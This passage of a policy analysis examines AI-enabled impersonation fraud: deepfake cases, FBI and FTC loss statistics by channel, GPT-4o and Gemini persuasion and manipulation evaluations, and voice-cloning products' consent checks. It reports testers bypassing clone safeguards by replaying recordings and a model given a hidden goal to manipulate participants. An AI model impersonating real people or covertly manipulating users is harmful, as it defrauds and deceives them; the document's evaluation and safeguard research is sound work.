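Hong Kong police said they publicized the Arup fraud because it was the first of its kind in the city and involved a large sum. Reporters choose cases for similar reasons, so published cases tend to involve famous companies, government ministers or unusual methods. Hong Kong police recorded only three deepfake fraud cases between the start of 2023 and the end of May 2024, compared with 31,843 technology crimes of all kinds in the first 11 months of 2023. Published cases help explain how a deception can work, but they don't show which medium fraudsters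 use most or which fails most often.

Losses from these frauds are also not always final. ANSA later reported that the €980,000 in the Italian case had been frozen in Dutch accounts and was being returned to Moratti. The energy firm's insurer, Euler Hermes, paid the firm's claim in full, although the money had disappeared after passing through Hungary and Mexico.

The evidence that fraudsters used AI is strongest in the Arup case, where both police and the company say that the fraudsters used fake voices and images. It is much weaker for the energy firm, since nobody recorded the call. Rüdiger Kirsch, a fraud expert at the insurer Euler Hermes, believed that the callers had used commercial voice software, and he found that a synthetic version of his own voice sounded real. This shows that the fraudsters could have used such software, but not that they did. The insurer didn't know which software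 was involved, and investigators never identified a suspect.

The Ferrari account comes from unnamed people, and the company declined to comment. It was unclear whether the Italian minister's voice was a recording or a live imitation, and la Repubblica reported that investigators weren't doing much to pursue the AI lead. Brightwell and her family suspect that the callers copied her daughter's voice from social media videos, but the AI Incident Database's *Sharon Brightwell* entry calls it an "alleged AI-enabled scam". A sobbing stranger might also have sounded like her daughter over the phone. The medium is uncertain even in the case charged in 2026. *Three charged after impersonating CEOs and attorneys in $129 million deepfake fraud* (Woollacott, 2026) describes a voice and video scheme, while Bot Mutiny reports that prosecutors refer to "voices or images" and don't name the tools.

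Investigators may also make the opposite mistake and record a cloned voice as an ordinary impersonation if it fools everyone. Philipp Amann of Europol, the European police agency, said in 2019 that there might have been earlier AI frauds that victims hadn't reported or in which investigators hadn't recognized the technology.

The lesson about call-back checks holds whether the voice came from a generator or a talented mimic. But if a mimic made the call, the case provides no evidence about AI's marginal uplift, which is the capability a new model gives a wrongdoer beyond what existing tools already allow.

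## What fraud statistics show about each channel

Complaint databases include the ordinary frauds that journalists ignore, so they may give a fairer picture of which channels cost people money. The FBI's *2025 IC3 Annual Report*, published in April 2026, is the first in its series with a section on AI. The bureau's Internet Crime Complaint Center (IC3) received 1,008,597 complaints in 2025, with losses of $20.877 billion. It classed 22,364 of the complaints (2.2%) as AI-related, and these accounted for about $893 million (4.3%) of the losses.

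### AI-related complaints to the FBI

Investment fraud accounts for 71% of the AI-related losses. The table shows AI's share of each main type of fraud and compares the average AI-related loss with the average for all complaints of that type.

| Type of fraud | AI-related complaints | AI-related losses | AI's share of complaints | AI's share of losses | Mean loss, AI-related | Mean loss, all |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
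| Investment | 4,356 | $632.0 million | 6.0% | 7.3% | $145,100 | $118,500 |
| Business email compromise | 135 | $30.3 million | 0.5% | 1.0% | $224,100 | $123,000 |
| Tech support | 574 | $19.5 million | 1.2% | 0.9% | $33,900 | $44,700 |
| Romance and confidence | 626 | $19.0 million | 2.7% | 2.0% | $30,400 | $40,100 |
| Employment | 691 | $12.6 million | 2.8% | 3.5% | $18,200 | $14,700 |
| Government impersonation | 260 | $7.1 million | 0.8% | 0.9% | $27,200 | $24,600 |
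| All complaints | 22,364 | $893.3 million | 2.2% | 4.3% | $39,900 | $20,700 |

The average AI-related complaint involved almost twice the usual loss, partly because investment fraud, which causes high losses with or without AI, makes up a large part of these complaints. The difference therefore doesn't show that AI makes a fraud twice as profitable. AI-related complaints of a known type had a mean loss of about $59,000. If each had involved the average loss for its type, the mean would have been about $49,000, so the mix of crimes explains roughly three-quarters of the difference between $59,000 and the overall mean of $20,700.

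Even the remaining difference is uncertain. The FBI's breakdown by type covers only 13,496 of the 22,364 complaints and about $799 million of the losses, and the bureau doesn't explain the gap. Some of the means also depend on very few cases. A single loss the size of Arup's would equal 85% of the AI-related total for business email compromise, a type of fraud that diverts payments by hijacking or imitating a business contact. (Despite the name, the FBI's definition also covers phone numbers and virtual meetings, so a fraud like Arup's would belong there.)

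Victims lost over $5 million to "distress" scams, in which a caller poses as a relative in trouble. The FBI includes these under romance and confidence fraud. It doesn't give the number of complaints, so the mean loss is unknown. It is also unclear whether the $5 million covers all such calls or only those in which victims mentioned AI. Either way, calls using a relative's cloned voice account for no more than about 0.6% of the AI-related losses.

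### What the AI label leaves out

IC3 labels a complaint "AI related" if it mentions AI, even if nobody has established that the fraudster used it. Victims who never suspect a fake won't mention AI, so the most convincing fakes are the most likely to go uncounted. Other victims may blame AI when the fraudster was a talented mimic.

Some investment complaints may mention AI because the fraudster was pretending to sell it. *The Rising Scam Economy* (2026), testimony to Congress from the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main American consumer protection agency, describes cases against companies that made false claims about AI products, including claims that the products would make customers money. A victim who paid for a nonexistent AI trading program would have good reason to mention AI, even if a person wrote every message and no synthetic media were involved. The FBI doesn't separate such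 cases, so the $632 million could be too high as well as too low.

The FBI puts total investment losses at more than $8 billion and concludes that many victims don't realize how far AI may be involved. But the gap between that total and the losses in complaints that mention AI isn't evidence of this, because it would be the same if most investment frauds used no AI. There is better evidence that victims often don't know they are being defrauded at all. In 2025 an FBI operation against cryptocurrency investment fraud contacted 3,780 people while the scams were still going on, and 78% were unaware of the fraud, according to Techlicious, a consumer technology site. People in that position don't file complaints, with or without a mention of AI.

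The label probably also misses AI-written text more often than cloned voices. Parents who learn that their daughter never called have to explain the voice they heard, and cloning is an obvious answer. Someone who lost money after weeks of friendly chat has little reason to wonder who drafted the messages, even though the scam workers whom Gressel and colleagues interviewed used ChatGPT every day. The total for distress calls is small despite this likely bias, which suggests that investment fraud causes far greater financial losses than calls in a relative's cloned voice.

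The FBI's types of crime do not correspond to types of media, because each complaint has only one type, whatever media the fraudster used. According to the FBI, a cryptocurrency investment scam may begin with a text message, an advertisement or a dating profile and then move to a messaging app. So-called investment clubs add AI-generated videos and voices of celebrities or executives. All of this would appear in the table as "investment".

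### Reports by contact method

The FTC groups its figures by how the fraudster first made contact, which is closer to a ranking of channels. *U.S. Fraud and Identity Theft Losses Topped $15.8 Billion In 2025*, an article by the credit-reporting company Experian, reproduces the FTC's table for 2025. The figures for the share losing money are estimates, explained below.

| First contact | Reports | Estimated share losing money | Median loss | Total losses |
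|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text message | 411,424 | 7–8% | $1,000 | $639 million |
| Email | 361,081 | 11–14% | $415 | $569 million |
| Phone call | 290,427 | 15–19% | $1,835 | $1,108 million |
| Website or app | 221,923 | 55–69% | $169 | $1,116 million |
| Social media | 197,776 | 56–70% | $300 | $2,053 million |

The FTC's *Reported losses to scams on social media eight times higher* (2026) gives each channel's share of the reports that involved a loss: 31% for websites and apps, 28% for social media, 11% for calls, 10% for email and 7% for texts. These shares depend partly on how many reports each channel received, so dividing them by the number of reports better compares the chance of a loss. By that calculation, a report about a phone call was about twice as likely to involve a loss as one about a text, and a report about social media was about eight times as likely.

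Turning those ratios into percentages requires one known rate. The FTC's *Consumer Sentinel Network Data Book 2024* (2025) says that 11% of reports about email involved a loss in 2024. The lower end of each range in the table assumes that this rate held in 2025. The upper end starts instead from a 2024 figure of 70% for social media, which Tom's Guide's *FTC says Americans lost $12 billion to scams last year* words loosely. Both starting points give similar results and the same order, though websites and social media are too close to separate.

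Social media has one of the lowest median losses but the highest total, because many losses are small and a few are very large. The estimates imply a mean loss of about $15,000 to $18,000, compared with a median of $300. The FTC reports that more than 40% of people who lost money through social media had ordered something from an advertisement, while investment scams accounted for $1.1 billion of the losses.

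This mix also explains much of the high share of people who report losing money. People rarely report a fraudulent shop until they have paid for something that didn't arrive, but they often report a fake bank message that they recognized at once. In the FTC's 2024 data, 76% of reports about online shopping involved a loss, compared with 22% of those about impostors. The difference between social media and email may therefore reflect what people report more than how easily they are fooled.

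Data from the Better Business Bureau (BBB), a network of American consumer organizations, partly agree with the FTC's. BBB (2026) lists phone calls first among the contact methods people reported in 2025, followed by email and text messages, whereas the FTC received more reports about texts than about either calls or email. Social media again had the highest share of reports with a loss, according to Greenwich Free Press' *BBB Report Highlights Riskiest Scams and Growing Fraud Trends*. The FTC's database includes reports from the BBB and from IC3, so this agreement is weaker confirmation than it would be from independent sources, and adding the agencies' totals would count some frauds twice.

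People in every age group under 80 lost more money to fraud through social media than through any other channel, but those aged 80 and over lost more through phone calls than through social media. Cooke and colleagues found that older people's accuracy fell most steeply for media with sound, which might contribute to this difference. A simpler explanation is that people over 80 might use social media less.

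### Missing reports

The FTC cites research in which only 4.8% of victims of mass-market fraud complained to a Better Business Bureau or a government agency. Adjusting for this underreporting, the FTC estimates that fraud may have cost American consumers as much as $195.9 billion in 2024, about 16 times the losses people reported.

Victims in some channels are probably more likely to complain than victims in others, so the totals are far too low and may also rank the channels wrongly. Someone who lost a retirement fund has more reason to file a report than someone who lost $30, and the victim of a fake romance may be more ashamed to report it than the victim of a fake shop.

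Only 58% of the FTC's fraud reports in 2025 included a contact method, and those reports account for about 45% of the reported losses. More than half of the losses can't be assigned to a channel, which is enough to change the ranking of channels by total losses if people leave out one channel more often than the others.

### Misuse cases by medium

None of these agencies publishes a count of AI frauds by text, audio, image and video. The closest source is *Generative AI Misuse* (Marchal, Xu and colleagues, 2024), a Google DeepMind study of press and social media reports from January 2023 to March 2024. It covers 191 cases and records the tactics and media in each. A case could involve several tactics and several media, so the counts add up to more than 191.

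| Use of AI | Images | Text | Audio | Video |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All tactics that exploit AI's capabilities | 86 | 78 | 51 | 43 |
| Impersonating a real person | 4 | 3 | 28 | 21 |

Images lead the first row because it covers every kind of misuse, including political propaganda and sexual images made without consent. Audio and video dominate impersonation, which was also the most common tactic in scams and fraud, making up 22 of the 45 tactics the study linked to that goal. The study doesn't break down the scams by medium, but if impersonators in scams used the same media as impersonators in general, about 19 of those 22 would involve audio or video.

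These counts include the Arup call and, like the published fraud cases, favor sensational incidents, as Marchal and colleagues acknowledge. An AI-written email that persuades a clerk to change a supplier's bank details would rarely make the news, and the clerk might never learn that AI wrote it. The collection also ends in March 2024, before many of the generators in the recent experiments existed.

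### Why the rankings disagree

| Measure | Order, highest first |
|---|---|
| Number of reports (FTC, 2025) | Text message, email, phone, website or app, social media |
| Share of reports with a loss (estimated from FTC data) | Social media and websites or apps, phone, email, text message |
| Median loss (FTC, 2025) | Phone, text message, email, social media, website or app |
| Total losses (FTC, 2025) | Social media, website or app, phone, text message, email |
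| AI misuse of all kinds (Marchal and colleagues, 2023–24) | Images, text, audio, video |
| AI impersonation (Marchal and colleagues, 2023–24) | Audio, video, images, text |

Text messages come first by number of reports and last by the share that involve a loss. There is no contradiction in this, because reported losses combine several quantities:

reported losses = attempts × share of targets who pay × average loss × share of losses that victims report

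A cheap channel such as text messaging can lead in fraud reports but account for relatively low losses. A phone call takes a person's time, so the caller has reason to pursue larger sums. Phone calls accounted for 29% fewer reports than texts in 2025 but 73% higher losses.

Perception experiments measure only part of the second quantity, since people can miss a fake and still refuse to pay. Readers in Groh and colleagues' experiments could barely tell invented political speeches from real ones, yet people who report scam texts have rarely lost money. The readers had only the words to judge, while someone who receives a parcel notice can recognize it as a scam because they haven't ordered anything, even if the writing sounds natural.

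The high median loss for phone fraud may show the danger of phone calls in general and very little about how well cloned voices deceive people. The FTC doesn't record whether a voice was synthetic, and most callers may have used their own. A live caller can also answer objections and stay on the line while the victim makes the transfer, which would raise losses without any imitation.

Many impostors don't need a familiar voice either. According to the FTC, Americans reported losing $3.5 billion to impostors in 2025, including nearly $1 billion to people posing as businesses and about $920 million to people posing as government officials. Among the businesses impersonated, banks accounted for the largest losses. Hardly anyone knows what their bank's fraud department sounds like, so cloning a voice would add little. AI could still help these callers by replacing a foreign accent or running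 many calls at once, but experiments on recognizing voices don't measure those advantages.

The FBI could make its AI figures more useful by asking on the complaint form why the victim suspects AI, whether the fraudster posed as someone the victim knew, and which message, call or video persuaded the victim to pay. The last answer matters most in a case like Arup's, where the employee didn't believe the first contact, a written message.

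## GPT-4o's voice and text tests, and which media to evaluate first

Laboratories use dangerous-capability evaluations to test whether an AI model can do something that could cause serious harm, usually before they release it. They have rarely compared media in these tests, but OpenAI did so with GPT-4o, a model that can hold a spoken conversation as well as write. The *GPT-4o System Card* (2024) reports how far the model changed people's political opinions through text and through speech.

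### The 2024 persuasion tests

Persuasion was then one of four risk categories in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, the company's policy for handling potentially catastrophic risks from its models. It was the only category OpenAI tested in audio as well as text. The company set the thresholds for each risk level in advance.

In the text tests, participants read articles by GPT-4o or chatted with it about selected political topics. OpenAI compared how much this changed their opinions with how much articles by professional writers did. Overall, the AI material was no more persuasive, but it did better than the human articles in three of twelve comparisons. OpenAI rated the text risk as just inside "medium". It gave each model the rating of its riskiest category, so text persuasion alone made GPT-4o a medium-risk model.

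The voice tests measured changes in hypothetical party preferences among more than 3,800 people in US states where analysts considered the Senate race safe, presumably so that the experiment couldn't influence a close election. Participants listened to an audio clip by GPT-4o or a human, or had a spoken conversation with one of them. The AI clips shifted opinions 78% as much as the human clips, and the AI conversations 65% as much as the human ones. A week later, OpenAI found effects close to zero, at 0.8% for the AI conversations and −0.72% for the AI clips. It rated the voice risk as low.

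In the online summary of its *GPT-4o System Card*, OpenAI concluded that voice did not meaningfully increase the risks its framework covered. The tests don't show that GPT-4o was less persuasive in speech than in writing, because the voice and text tests measured different opinions and each rating depended on a comparison with people using the same medium. Suppose a human article shifts opinions by 5 points and a human recording shifts them by 8. An AI article that matches the human one would also shift them by 5 points, while an AI recording with 78% of the human effect would shift them by about 6.2. The AI recording would get the lower rating even though it shifted opinions more.

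A newer experiment, in *A Model of Multi-turn Human Persuadability Using Probabilistic Belief Tracing* (2026), found that AI models changed people's beliefs in both text and audio conversations, compared with control conversations. But the audio group had only 24 people, who could read a transcript as they listened, so the result doesn't isolate the effect of the voice.

### Why persuasion isn't impersonation

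OpenAI's voice tests measured whether GPT-4o changed listeners' party preferences, not whether listeners mistook it for somebody they knew. A voice model could be poor at political argument but excellent at fraud, because an impostor only has to convince people of a false identity and doesn't need to change their opinions.

Political persuasion and fraud also work on different timescales. A political message whose effect fades within a week may not change any votes. A fraudster needs the victim to believe them only until the money has been sent, and the caller who defrauded the British energy firm demanded payment within an hour.

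OpenAI discussed impersonation separately in the system card, under unauthorized voice generation. It acknowledged that imitated voices could increase fraud, and it had noticed that GPT-4o occasionally copied the user's voice by accident. It therefore restricted the model to preset voices and added a classifier to block any others. OpenAI reported that the classifier caught every meaningful departure from the preset voice in its internal tests. That result doesn't show how many listeners an imitation would deceive if it got past the classifier.

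### What OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the EU require now

OpenAI's original framework rated persuasion risk on a scale from "low" to "critical", and GPT-4o received its highest rating in that category. Eight months after publishing the GPT-4o system card, OpenAI dropped persuasion from the framework. The new version, *Preparedness Framework* (2025), tracks three areas: biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. OpenAI said in *Updating our Preparedness Framework* that it would handle persuasion in other ways, including its rules for model behavior, restrictions on political campaigning and lobbying, and investigations of misuse.

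Fortune (2025) reported that safety experts were divided over the new framework, with some praising its clearer risk categories and others raising concerns. *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, a commentary on the forum LessWrong, objects specifically to the removal of persuasion.

In May 2026, OpenAI addressed manipulation again in a separate document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, which explains how the company complies with California's frontier AI law and the European Union's code of practice. The framework lists harmful manipulation as one of four systemic risks, but calls the approach to it "exploratory" and sets no risk tiers for it. OpenAI says that monitoring after release may address manipulation better than evaluations beforehand.

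The framework's definition of manipulation focuses on influence operations, election interference and similar campaigns. Fraud would also be unlikely to cause what the framework considers severe harm, such as more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in losses from a single incident. About 39 frauds the size of Arup's would add up to $1 billion, and all the AI-related losses reported to the FBI in 2025 came to $893 million.

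Google DeepMind has gone further with testing. It introduced a threshold for harmful manipulation in September 2025 (Google DeepMind, 2025), and version 3.1 of its *Frontier Safety Framework* (Google DeepMind, 2026), published in April 2026, keeps the threshold as an exploratory measure. A model reaches it if the model can "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behavior" in high-stakes settings and severe harm could reasonably result. The change has to happen during people's interactions with the model, so the threshold fits a manipulative chatbot better than a fraudster who generates a voice message and sends it to someone else. Version 3.1 also introduced lower thresholds for significant but not severe harm, though not for manipulation.

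*Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar et al., 2026) describes how Google DeepMind tests for this. The researchers asked 10,101 people in the United Kingdom, the United States and India to consider a public policy, an investment or a dietary supplement. Some chatted with Gemini 3 Pro, which had a hidden goal of promoting one option, while others read cards that favored one option. The researchers then measured people's beliefs and actions, such as whether they would sign a petition or invest part of a bonus.

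The model influenced people most on investments and least on supplements. In the policy experiments, 30.3% of its responses contained manipulative tactics when the researchers told it to use them, compared with 8.8% when they gave it only the hidden goal. Yet the model often changed what people believed or did about equally under both instructions. Counting manipulative tactics in a model's output is therefore a poor substitute for measuring its effect on people.

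All these experiments used text. Akbulut and colleagues also excluded the use of AI as a tool for making deceptive material, the use that matters in most impersonation fraud. King's *Protecting people from harmful manipulation* (2026) says Google DeepMind will study audio, video and image inputs next. It is unclear whether that will include voices and videos the model produces. xAI also lists harmful manipulation among the capabilities it assesses in its *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026).

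CSET, a policy research center at Georgetown University, reports that providers under the safety chapter of the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI models must always assess four risks, including harmful manipulation. The code had 29 signatories in February 2026, according to the newsletter *GPAI Signatory Taskforce* (2026), which listed August 2, 2026 as the start of full enforcement. At a July meeting described in CADE's *EU GPAI taskforce discusses systemic risks and copyright transparency*, officials discussed how monitoring real-world use after release could support risk assessments.

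The list of four risks doesn't require tests in any particular medium. The *Safety and Security Chapter* (2025) applies only to providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk. EU law presumes such risk when training a model takes more than 10^25 computing operations, and a dedicated speech generator probably needs far fewer. The makers of the voice clones in the recent experiments, such as ElevenLabs and Cartesia, may therefore have no duty under this chapter to test them.

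### Four rules for choosing what to test first

A laboratory or regulator with a limited budget has to decide which medium to evaluate first. Four simple rules lead to different answers.

| Evaluate first the medium... | Order |
|---|---|
| whose fakes people detect worst | Text and audio about level, then images, then video |
| with the highest recorded losses | Written messages, then phone calls; images and video unknown |
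| where AI has the most marginal uplift | Audio and video, then images, then text |
| whose generators are improving fastest | Images, then audio; text and video unknown |

The order for detection comes from some of the hardest recent tests. In 2025, people who seldom write with AI could barely recognize GPT-4o's articles, and listeners did no better with ElevenLabs voice clones. People did slightly better with Midjourney v7 images, and better still with silent video from Veo 3 and other generators. But frequent ChatGPT users recognized the articles so well that using their results would move text from first place to last. The rule also puts video last, even though a video meeting removed the Arup employee's doubts.

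Recorded losses measure actual harm, but they are better used alongside other evidence than as the only basis for deciding which media to evaluate first. In 2025 Americans reported losing only about $100 million more to frauds that began with a text message or email than to those that began with a phone call. Many of these frauds may not have used AI, and the larger losses through social media can't be divided among text, audio, image and video. A laboratory that waits for losses will also test each new capability only after criminals have profited from it. Google DeepMind considers past incidents alongside other evidence when deciding whether a model's safeguards are adequate.

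A developer needs to know what difference its model would make, and marginal uplift comes closer to measuring that. In Tang and Groh's 2026 test, cloning with Cartesia Sonic 3 raised the rate at which listeners accepted the wrong voice from 26% to 59%, while AI writing by itself added nothing to the click rate of a generic phishing email. Nobody seems to have measured uplift for video, but it may be larger than for voice, because before AI a talented mimic could imitate a voice while hardly anyone could fake a video meeting with a chief financial officer.

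This rule's weakness is that its answer depends on the baseline. Google DeepMind defines its thresholds relative to a world without generative AI, but when it decides whether to release a model, it also considers what other public models can already do. Against that second baseline, almost any new voice model adds little. If six releases in a row each raised the acceptance of clones by 5.5 points, none would look urgent, but together they would raise it from 26% to 59%.

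Speed of improvement is the hardest rule to apply, because few researchers repeat the same test. People find images from models released since 2025 much harder to identify than those from early Midjourney models, and the two rounds of the speech listening game suggest a smaller decline in accuracy for audio. Text and video have no comparable series of tests. The rule also gives low priority to a medium in which people are already guessing, since their scores can't fall much further. Google DeepMind may test more often when progress is fast, and speed is probably more useful for deciding how often to test than for choosing a medium.

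### A simple model of expected loss

Each rule looks at only part of the harm. A simple model combines the parts:

expected loss = attempts × chance of being believed × chance of acting once believed × loss per victim

added loss = expected loss with the new model − expected loss without it

The next table applies this to one imaginary criminal group over a month. All the inputs are invented.

| Invented input | Phone calls, no clone | Phone calls, voice clone | Messages, no AI | Messages, AI-written |
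|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attempts | 1,000 | 1,000 | 200,000 | 500,000 |
| Chance of being believed | 10% | 40% | 2% | 2% |
| Chance of acting once believed | 20% | 20% | 5% | 5% |
| Loss per victim | $10,000 | $10,000 | $1,000 | $1,000 |
| Expected loss | $200,000 | $800,000 | $200,000 | $500,000 |

The voice clone does more damage than the AI-written messages, adding $600,000 compared with $300,000. The clone makes each call more convincing, while the writing model only lets the group send more messages.

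The number of attempts can reverse this order. Each message has an expected value of $1 to the group (2% × 5% × $1,000), so written messages overtake the clone once the group sends more than 800,000. At a million messages, the writing model adds $800,000. The number of attempts also has the widest plausible range of any input, because automation could multiply messages a hundredfold, while the chance of being believed can't exceed 100%.

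The same applies to calls. If an AI agent could make the calls without a human operator, and the group made 10,000 instead of 1,000, the expected loss would rise to $8 million. A laboratory that tests only how convincing a voice is would miss this increase.

Ordinary office rules matter too. If call-back checks made people who believe the caller half as likely to pay, the clone would add only $300,000, the same as the messages, even though nobody had become better at recognizing a fake voice.

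The result here also depends on the baseline. If the group can already buy an equally good clone for $5 a month, a new voice model adds nothing to the $800,000 the group takes. The lack of any increase is relevant to a developer deciding whether its own release makes things worse, while the $800,000 total is relevant to a regulator deciding which existing tools to examine.

Multiplying averages also underestimates the true loss if the people who believe a caller most readily have the most money to lose. The average is also a poor guide to rare disasters, and the loss from one fraud like Arup's would exceed everything in the table.

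Despite these limits, the model helps show where an evaluation would be most useful. An experiment can measure whether people believe a cloned voice, which is the main unknown for that medium, but no experiment on readers can measure the main unknown for mass messages, which is how many messages criminals will send. OpenAI's preference for monitoring is therefore reasonable for mass written campaigns but much less so for voice clones. Laboratories should probably test live voice impersonation first, then video calls. Long text conversations are also worth testing, because an AI agent may win more trust than a human scammer, as one did in the small WhatsApp experiment. Still images are a lower priority unless they support a claim for money.

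### Designing a better test

A useful evaluation would measure what people do when they receive a request that appears to come from someone they know. Researchers could recruit pairs of friends, relatives or colleagues, and ask one member of each pair for permission to clone their voice and face. The other member would later receive a harmless request, such as to move $5 of study money to another account. The researchers would randomly assign each recipient to one of seven groups.

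| How the request arrives | Who is behind it |
|---|---|
| Email | A human impostor |
| Email | An AI model posing as the acquaintance |
| Phone call | The real acquaintance |
| Phone call | A human impostor without a clone |
| Phone call | An impostor using a live voice clone |
| Video call | An impostor using a live fake face and voice |
| Email, then phone call | An AI model, then an impostor using the clone |

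Calls from the real acquaintance would show how often people refuse honest requests. Comparing the clone with the human impostor would show the clone's marginal uplift. Comparing the last group with the others would show whether an email makes a later call more convincing, or the reverse. Researchers should use several of the best current generators so that the results don't depend on one product.

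The phone calls should go through a real telephone network, since a bad connection can hide flaws or lead listeners to blame the connection for them. The calls should also be live, because a recipient may ask a question that a recording can't answer. Every impostor would get the same public information about the acquaintance, and the researchers would record which questions exposed the impostors.

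Immediately after the contact, a researcher would ask the recipient who had contacted them and whether anything had seemed odd. The researcher would then explain the study's purpose and have the recipient judge the naturalness of a new set of genuine and fake clips. The results could show whether people who do well on such clips are less likely to obey a fake request, which no experiment described so far has established.

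To distinguish 40% compliance from 25%, the researchers would need about 150 people per group, or just over 1,000 pairs in all. To distinguish 40% from 30%, they would need about 360 per group, or roughly 2,500 pairs. Both estimates assume the usual 5% significance level and an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

### Cost and ethics

OpenAI and Google DeepMind have already run larger studies, but their participants could take part online without bringing anyone they knew. This study would need live calls for five of its seven groups. With 150 people in each group and 15 minutes per call, the calls would take about 190 hours, which a large laboratory could easily pay for. Recruiting pairs of people who know each other would probably cost more. The nearest existing experiment, which staged scam calls between relatives or friends, had only seven pairs.

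A laboratory could check each new generator with short clips and run the full test only once a year or when the clip scores change sharply. The clip scores would be a useful warning only if the full tests had shown that these scores predict what people do. Results from one country may not apply in another. In Akbulut and colleagues' study, participants in India differed significantly from those in the United Kingdom or the United States in 22 of 24 comparisons.

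The main ethical difficulty is that people can't consent to a specific deception and also be unprepared for it. One compromise is to ask for general consent, where participants agree that they might receive a misleading message or call in the next two months and that they can withdraw at any time. This would still make some of them more careful, as may have happened with the older volunteers in the 2025 phishing trial. Researchers could estimate this effect by contacting some people after a week and others after two months.

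Akbulut and colleagues offer a precedent for the rest of the procedure. They gave participants cover stories about testing a financial or health platform, and invented the charities, funds and supplements. An internal ethics board chaired by independent academics supervised the work. Afterwards, participants watched a video, read an explanation and had to pass a quiz on what had been false. OpenAI also tried to undo its experiment's effects by playing participants clips that argued for the opposing side.

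An impersonation study would need further protections because it involves real relationships. Researchers should get the script approved by the person whose voice they clone, and delete the clone when the study ends. They should explain the deception to participants within minutes, so that no one stays angry with a friend who never called. Participants who comply may feel ashamed, so researchers should also tell them how many others did the same.

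No ethics board should allow researchers to imitate a sobbing daughter after a car crash, even though criminals do this. But a test with calm requests and $5 at stake can't show how people respond to panic, or to an order to transfer millions. People might comply more readily than in a real scam because so little money is involved, or less readily because there is no emergency. Evidence about how people respond in these situations would have to come from interviews with victims and better complaint forms.

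## OpenAI's Voice Engine, and which releases need the strictest safeguards

A laboratory that finds its model can impersonate people has to decide whether to release it, to whom and with what controls. OpenAI faced that decision with Voice Engine, which can read text aloud in a person's voice after a single 15-second recording. In March 2024 the company described the model publicly but chose not to make it generally available.

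### From Voice Engine to Custom Voices

OpenAI's *Expanding on how Voice Engine works and our safety research* (2024) explains how the model imitates voices. The model learned from recordings paired with transcripts which sounds a speaker is likely to make for a given text. To imitate someone new from a sample recording, it starts with random noise and removes the noise in steps until the result resembles how that person would say the words. It needs no retraining for each speaker, so it can copy a stranger as easily as a hired actor, and only OpenAI's rules restrict whose voice it copies.

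Voice Engine had already been powering ChatGPT's voice mode since September 2023 and OpenAI's text-to-speech service for developers since November, always in voices based on recordings by professional actors. OpenAI held back the ability to add a new voice.

In *Navigating the Challenges and Opportunities of Synthetic Voices* (2024), OpenAI said it was not releasing Voice Engine widely because of the risk of misuse, especially in an election year. It also wanted to give others time to prepare, and urged banks to stop accepting a customer's voice as proof of identity. Eight months later, the BBC reported that a cloned voice had passed bank security checks. Senator Maggie Hassan cited the case in letters to voice-cloning companies, which the Joint Economic Committee (2026) published.

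A few partners had been testing Voice Engine since late 2023. They had to get the original speaker's explicit consent and tell audiences that the voice was AI-generated, and they couldn't let their own users create voices. OpenAI watermarked the output and monitored how partners used it. One group of doctors restored the voice of a young patient who had lost her fluent speech to a brain tumor, using audio from a video she had recorded for a school project.

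OpenAI seems never to have put Voice Engine on general sale under that name, but it now sells a similar service called Custom Voices. Salama (2025), in *Updates for developers building with voice*, announced "broader access" to it, but still only for eligible customers. In its current instructions, OpenAI requires the speaker to record a set sentence of consent and then a voice sample of up to 60 seconds. It rejects the consent recording if the speaker departs from the script, and the sample if the voice doesn't match the consent recording.

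It is unclear whether Custom Voices runs on Voice Engine or a successor. Voice Engine is probably close to retirement, because OpenAI will shut off two older speech models, tts-1 and tts-1-hd, on January 6, 2027, and these appear to be behind the 2023 service for developers. Snell (2026), in *OpenAI silences familiar voices*, points out that visually impaired people will also lose voices they have listened to for years.

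The consent sentence is the same for everyone, and OpenAI publishes it. A fraudster is unlikely to find a recording of a finance director reading it aloud, but could pass the check with a voice clone made with another company's tool. Someone who has lost the ability to speak can't read the sentence, so the patient with the school video might fail the check unless OpenAI made an exception.

In September 2026, OpenAI's *Build more natural voice experiences with GPT‑Live‑1 in the API* introduced a model that can listen and speak at the same time, works over the telephone and accepts custom voices. OpenAI now offers selected customers a cloned voice that can hold a conversation, which is a more powerful tool than the one it withheld in 2024.

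### Products that anyone could use

While OpenAI held Voice Engine back, other companies sold voice cloning to anyone who signed up, and some gave it away. In March 2025, Consumer Reports, an American consumer organization, published a test of six products. NBC Miami reported what each one required before cloning a voice.

| Product | Consent check in March 2025 | Price of a clone |
|---|---|---|
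| ElevenLabs | Tick a box | $5 |
| Speechify, PlayHT and Lovo | Tick a box | Free |
| Resemble AI | Record the voice in real time | $1 |
| Descript | Record a specific consent statement | Free |

The testers got past Resemble AI's check by playing a recording from a computer. NBC Miami therefore counts five products with safeguards that are easy to bypass, while Consumer Reports' *Do These 6 AI Voice Cloning Companies Do Enough to Prevent Misuse?* counts four that failed to take basic steps. Descript had the best consent check but a weak identity check. Claburn reported in The Register that Descript, Speechify, Lovo and PlayHT asked new customers only for a name and an email address. A consent check can stop someone from making a clone, while an identity check mostly helps investigators find whoever made one.

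According to Axios' *AI voice-cloning scams* (2025), Consumer Reports recommended that companies require a unique consent statement and watermark their audio. A unique statement would stop a customer from reusing an old recording, but a good clone made with another service could still read it.

Some companies have since added controls. ElevenLabs said in Axios' *Senator presses AI voice cloning companies on stopping scammers* (2026) that it blocks the cloning of celebrities and public figures and uses software and people to look for violations. Hassan had asked for figures that would be much more useful than a list of safeguards, including how often the block works and how many unauthorized clones the company discovered only after a user had made them.

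Speechify now shows customers a script for the speaker to read. The Consumer Federation of America's *Draft Complaint* (2026), dated July 27, reports that the product accepted a recording of any words, or an uploaded file, and then asked the customer to tick the same kind of box as before. The testers cloned Joe Biden's voice from a speech and had it repeat the fake 2024 robocall that told New Hampshire voters to stay home. They also produced a call from a frightened grandchild who needed $5,000 for bail. The federation wants regulators to act against Speechify, so its legal conclusions are those of an opponent, but anyone with an account could repeat the tests. Cloning is no longer free on Speechify's current price list, and the cheapest plan that includes it costs $19 a month.

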